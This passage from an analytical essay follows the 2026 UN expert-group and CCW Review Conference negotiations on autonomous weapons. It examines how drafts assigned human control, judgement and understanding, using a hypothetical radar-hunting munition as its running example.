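In the draft's most direct sentence on understanding, states should ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are understood. But the words "are understood by" are followed by methods (testing and training), where a reader would expect people. The reader has to infer who should understand the weapon from who gets the training, which is both the chain of command and the operators.

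The passage about effects is more demanding than the ones on training, because it requires knowledge of the place as well as the weapon. But "those responsible for their use" is plural, and the draft did not settle whether each of these people must be able to anticipate the effects or whether they need only be able to do so together. Boulanin and colleagues left the same gap in their definition of a user.

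### "Control and human judgment"

For the September session, the chair changed the phrase "human judgement and control", used in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of an afternoon on the change, although it looks like a minor edit.

Pakistan objected that "human" now described only judgement and not control, so a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that humans define the area, limit the duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Norway feared that the human role would shrink as armed forces handed more tasks to machines. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to apply the word "human" to both judgement and control.

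Israel supported the change because it thought the old order could lead readers to infer continuous human supervision. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that focusing too narrowly on one moment in a weapon's life would miss the rest. British policy follows the same idea, with controls from design to use.

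Pakistan's worry was a little overstated, because the chair said in the next sentence that human beings exercise the control. Greece accepted the new order for that reason. But Finland showed that the worry had some basis. While arguing about when people can call off an attack, its delegate observed that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort one at any point. A munition that recognises a weather radar and turns away would be useful, but somebody must have told its designers about weather radars, and somebody must know whether the function works in the rain.

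Japan and the African Group held that judgement comes before control and informs it. This accurately describes the radar case, since a planner can't know which part of the map to exclude until somebody has judged that the weather radars are a problem. China held instead that human control over the weapon's effects already includes judgement, but it too preferred the earlier order. Sri Lanka held that putting judgement first also helped to keep commanders criminally liable, because guilt for war crimes depends on human intent and knowledge.

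Belgium reminded delegates that even "human judgment and control" was a compromise for the many delegations that had started from "meaningful human control". The session programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that day with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### Must somebody judge each use?

Under the chair's new text, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. Several delegations disliked this sentence, for incompatible reasons.

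Israel objected that the paragraph might require a human determination in each specific use, which it said the law does not demand and which seemed to contradict the idea of indirect control. Israel wanted the paragraph to deal with the legal outcome and leave open how an armed force reaches it. Its own version kept "directly or indirectly" but replaced the human determination with the condition that the use "will comply".

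A rule about outcomes can miss a careless launch, because such launches often turn out well. A commander who had never heard of the four weather radars would still cause no wrongful strike about four times in five, and the use might then look lawful. Israel was willing to consider an American suggestion that would help with this problem by requiring people to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. With that wording, the rule would again require a person to do the weighing.

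Pakistan thought the chair's sentence was too weak. Its delegate said the point was perhaps one of grammar, "but in our view, with large consequences". The word "provided" makes a determination the condition for control, so a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Bangladesh worried that the determination might be only a general legal assessment, and wanted it to cover the circumstances of the particular attack.

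The ICRC took up a related point from New Zealand, that people must carry their judgement into action. It agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. What the law requires, it said, is that humans control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack. This makes the operator's hand on the controls less important and somebody's knowledge of the area more so. (Singapore added a useful caution. The law judges effects that people could anticipate and does not expect perfect prediction, so a commander who knew of the 18.5% risk would not have to know which radar the munition might hit.)

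### The capacity to act on a judgement

Ireland proposed a replacement that several other delegations quoted or supported. The proposal explicitly stated that constant direct human control was unnecessary, but it required people to make the judgements the law calls for and to keep the ability to put them into effect "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore replied that this seemed to impose constant control after all. An air defence system may have only seconds before an incoming threat arrives, too few for a human to intervene meaningfully. Finland shared the concern and observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Finland would have kept the Irish sentence but cut its last phrase.

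Norway, which supported Ireland, thought Singapore had misread the proposal. Norway took it to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. An air defence crew could then make the main judgement before activation, by asking whether friendly or civilian aircraft are likely to cross the area. This reading is sensible, though the word "throughout" implies a broader requirement. Norway's own amendment was clearer because it tied the capacity to cases in which changing circumstances require a new assessment.

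Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may be diligent but have no means of stopping a munition, or have the means but be careless.

The United States accepted part of the concern, recognising that a long time could pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement or otherwise intervene. It noted that the GGE had agreed in 2019 that the law could require intervention where feasible.

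The proposals would have different effects if the weather changed. Suppose the commander reads a dry forecast at noon, judges the risk from the four weather radars acceptable and launches the munition for six hours. Heavy rain moves in at three. On Pakistan's reading of the chair's sentence, the commander satisfied it at noon. Under Norway's amendment, somebody must reassess the risk and have a way to act on the result, such as a recall signal. Under the American version, recall is necessary only if it is feasible. Recall isn't feasible if the designers never fitted a radio link, and the American wording alone would give them little reason to fit one.

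Even Norway's rule would achieve nothing if nobody on duty at three o'clock knew that rain affects the munition.

A more mechanical safeguard would limit the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. The December draft included such a limit, but the chair had removed it by September, saying that "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway called the limit very practical, because the weapon would have to stop until a human reauthorised it.

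The radar case supports Norway's position. If rain causes the munition's errors, it might attack all four weather radars in one storm. A limit of one attack would stop it after the first and give the commander a chance to look again. The limit would help only if the commander could find out what the munition had hit. At Kunduz, that news took much longer than one burst of fire to reach the people who could stop the attack.

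### Which human?

The chair's text said that "those responsible" for a weapon's use could limit its effects. The US delegation called this "overly limiting", because the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be those responsible for its use. This is true of the radar-hunting munition. A programmer could make it hold fire in heavy rain, and a planner could redraw the search area, though neither may be responsible for the launch.

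The American replacement, however, did not specify who had the duty to limit the effects. It listed measures that limit civilian deaths, injuries and damage, including restrictions on area and duration and changes to the time or place of the attack. The delegation also thought "can limit" too weak, because the law requires people to actually limit the effects where necessary. The American text was stricter on this point, but the ICRC defended "can" as part of a minimum that was already flexible.

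The United States considered it necessary for every attack to have a responsible chain of human command and control, measures to limit civilian harm, and an assessment of the anticipated effects, including civilian deaths and injuries. Staff could not make this assessment for the munition without combining its error rate with the map, so the American proposal comes close to requiring the calculation that nobody made in the original example. The proposal does not specify who must make the assessment, and the delegation added that how thorough it can be depends on the time available.

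The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University, which attended as observers, suggested specifying who must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. They proposed "those who plan or decide upon an attack", the phrase used in Article 57. Anticipating the effects would include assessing both the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

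This wording deals with the radar case better than any other in the September debate. It combines knowledge of the munition and knowledge of the place in one requirement, and it places that requirement on people a court could identify. But it omits the operator who carries out the attack without planning it or deciding upon it. That operator may be the one who notices a fifth weather radar transmitting, and is covered by the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The phrase is also still plural, although a group of planners can hardly be "able to anticipate" anything unless they talk to one another.

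Under one provision, a weapon could not substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be anybody, even an employee of the manufacturer who approved a change the weapon proposed. Belgium wanted the provision to specify "a human operating the system".

The danger is real because an engineer at the company might understand better than anyone why the munition would search further east, yet have no idea who lives there. Such people are valuable advisers, like the Raytheon technician who shouted at a Patriot crew not to shoot, but advising on an attack is different from having authority over it. Belgium's remedy also has a drawback. If "operating the system" covers only the person at the console, an operator could authorise the munition to leave an area that the commander had drawn to avoid the weather radars.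 A reference to the chain of command would have excluded the manufacturer's employee without letting the operator overrule the commander.

Other states wanted a looser rule. Israel would have allowed the weapon to change its parameters without a human, as long as the change did not violate the law, because lawful updates may occur within limits that people set earlier. China feared that the provision would lead to constant human control. It also considered the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" subjective, but was prepared to be flexible about it.

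Sri Lanka came closest to the operator-centred view. It said that allowing indirect control opened a legal loophole and that a responsible chain of command needed real-time control, though it accepted that some compromise might be necessary in practice. Few other states went that far, and even those that wanted strong rules, such as Norway and Pakistan, supported language saying that human control need not be constant or direct. A general requirement for an operator to watch every moment of an attack had largely disappeared from the talks.

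### Explainable to whom?

Delegates discussed understanding more directly on 2 September, when they turned to testing, training and accountability. The draft before them included a provision on making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico, Peru, Spain and Ukraine were among those that supported it. Ukraine considered it common sense that any responsible user or person in the chain of command would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

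France, Singapore and Japan accepted the idea but favoured qualifying it with "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia explained that a weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. This ties the standard to what a decision requires, much as functional understanding does.

The United Kingdom was the most specific about who should receive the explanation. It wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to "those making decisions over the development and use of the system". But it proposed guidance, training and instructions for everyone in the responsible chain of command and control, "in particular for those operating" the weapons.

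The two British suggestions would give an explanation to the people who make decisions and priority in training to operators. In the radar case, the officials who approve the munition and the commander who launches it would learn why it makes mistakes, while the operator would learn when to expect them. That division is reasonable as long as the operator learns enough to raise the alarm. The December draft had listed commanders and operators together, so the British wording moved the emphasis in training slightly towards operators.

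Meanwhile the provision on tests grew weaker. The December draft called for realistic simulations in operational environments. By September the text no longer described these environments as "variable". Utrecht University, also speaking for the Asia Pacific Institute, warned that this would allow tests in a narrow range of conditions that did not match the weapon's actual use, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Britain thought simulations might not be necessary in every case, while Australia and Ukraine wanted to keep them realistic.

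The Utrecht statement also allowed for the possibility that the four disputed terms would be rejected. Some delegations had said that the terms, including predictability, do not correspond to existing legal duties. The statement replied that predictability underlies several of those duties, because nobody can take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing an attack's effects. But it conceded that the terms' meaning was uncertain, and thought the GGE would do better to work their substance into the text than to list them as labels.

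By its account, the text already contained much of that substance. The ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate in effect requires weapons to be predictable. The text covers explainability wherever it says that people should understand what a weapon can do. Traceability was the exception. Britain explained that the term usually refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, and would have treated it as part of explainability. Utrecht proposed a sentence requiring states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how the weapon had functioned.

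That sentence would have been useful. After the munition destroyed a weather station, a log of the signal it had matched and the weather at the time could show the testers a fault they had missed. Without that log, the next commander would rely on the same wrong number when launching.

### What the GGE adopted

On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets talks finish late without formally missing a deadline. The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday, but the report's official adoption date is Friday, the date the chair gave when he presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026). The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material from which states could build an agreement.

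Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the text "significantly watered down" but still good enough to start negotiations. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version:

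- removes the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- removes the references to design and development;
- cuts the reference to ethical considerations;
- narrows the scope from all international law to IHL.

The first of these deletions bears most directly on who must understand the weapon, because it removed explainability, the term that had led Britain to specify who should be able to understand a weapon's behaviour. If Utrecht was right, the deletion matters less than it appears to, because a commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects needs a predictable weapon whether or not the text says so. The loss of traceability is more serious, since by Utrecht's account little else in the draft covered it.

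Human Rights Watch does not mention the training provisions among the deletions, nor the separate requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. That is some reason to think both survived, though their wording may have changed. Even the December versions specified whom states were to train, but not who must understand a particular weapon in a particular place.

The deletion of design and development affects the people who make the weapon. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. That requirement covered an engineer deciding whether to make the munition hold fire in rain. Legal reviews give lawyers some influence over early decisions, and a provision on them was still in the text on the last afternoon. But a review examines what engineers have already made,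 often after the point when it was easiest to change.

The final text dropped a reference to ethics from a passage about the chain of command. The December draft had called for "due regard for ethical considerations" alongside a human assessment of legal obligations. A commander may still ask whether a lawful attack on a radar is worth the risk to the people in a weather station, but an instrument based on the final text would contain no reminder to do so.

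The report defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition mentions the operator only as someone who does not intervene, so it sets no requirement for what the operator must know or do.

Its author, Aurel Sari, is more troubled by a change to another phrase. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the final text describes one "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another system may confirm it and a third may strike, and these roles can change with the circumstances. People may therefore be unable to say in advance which combination will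 be the weapon.

If Sari is right, the definition makes the organisational view harder to carry out. Testers might know the munition's error rate with its own sensor, but not its error rate when it receives targets from a drone they don't know about. The people who run the drone would also become part of the chain, though they may not have been told that their pictures could trigger a strike. Sari also notes that equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack.

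Before the adoption, the chair put a further understanding of the definition on record. The text distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category within which the system itself chooses. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that a specific group is one that the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

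The chair's phrase is broader than the one from the Asia Pacific Institute and Utrecht because it adds the people who carry out the attack. It would have made a good list for a rule on understanding, but he used it only to explain who may pick the targets, and it places no duty on any of the three groups.

At the same meeting, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that words such as "must" reflect obligations each state already has, and that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard. It also read the rule on changing mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act within limits a human had authorised earlier. A state that wanted stronger rules could accept the same text as a first step towards a treaty. Three days earlier, Ukraine had said that leaving control and judgement without a full definition can be a deliberate strategy,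 but that states should choose it knowingly.

### The Review Conference

The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva for five days in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews.

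A majority was not enough to secure a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Early on 21 November, it gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW.

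Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate" that would delay protection while autonomous weapons were already reaching battlefields. The Swiss president of the conference expected the next two years to clarify which weapons the law prohibits and which ones states can merely regulate.

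How much anyone has to know will depend on the instrument's wording as well as its legal status. In the December draft, the provisions on understanding and training began with "States should". If negotiators kept that wording in a binding protocol, a state could ratify it and still send out the munition with an operator who had never heard of the weather radars. A political declaration that named the people who must know about the radars would not be legally binding, but it would give a defence ministry a clear instruction to put in its own rules.
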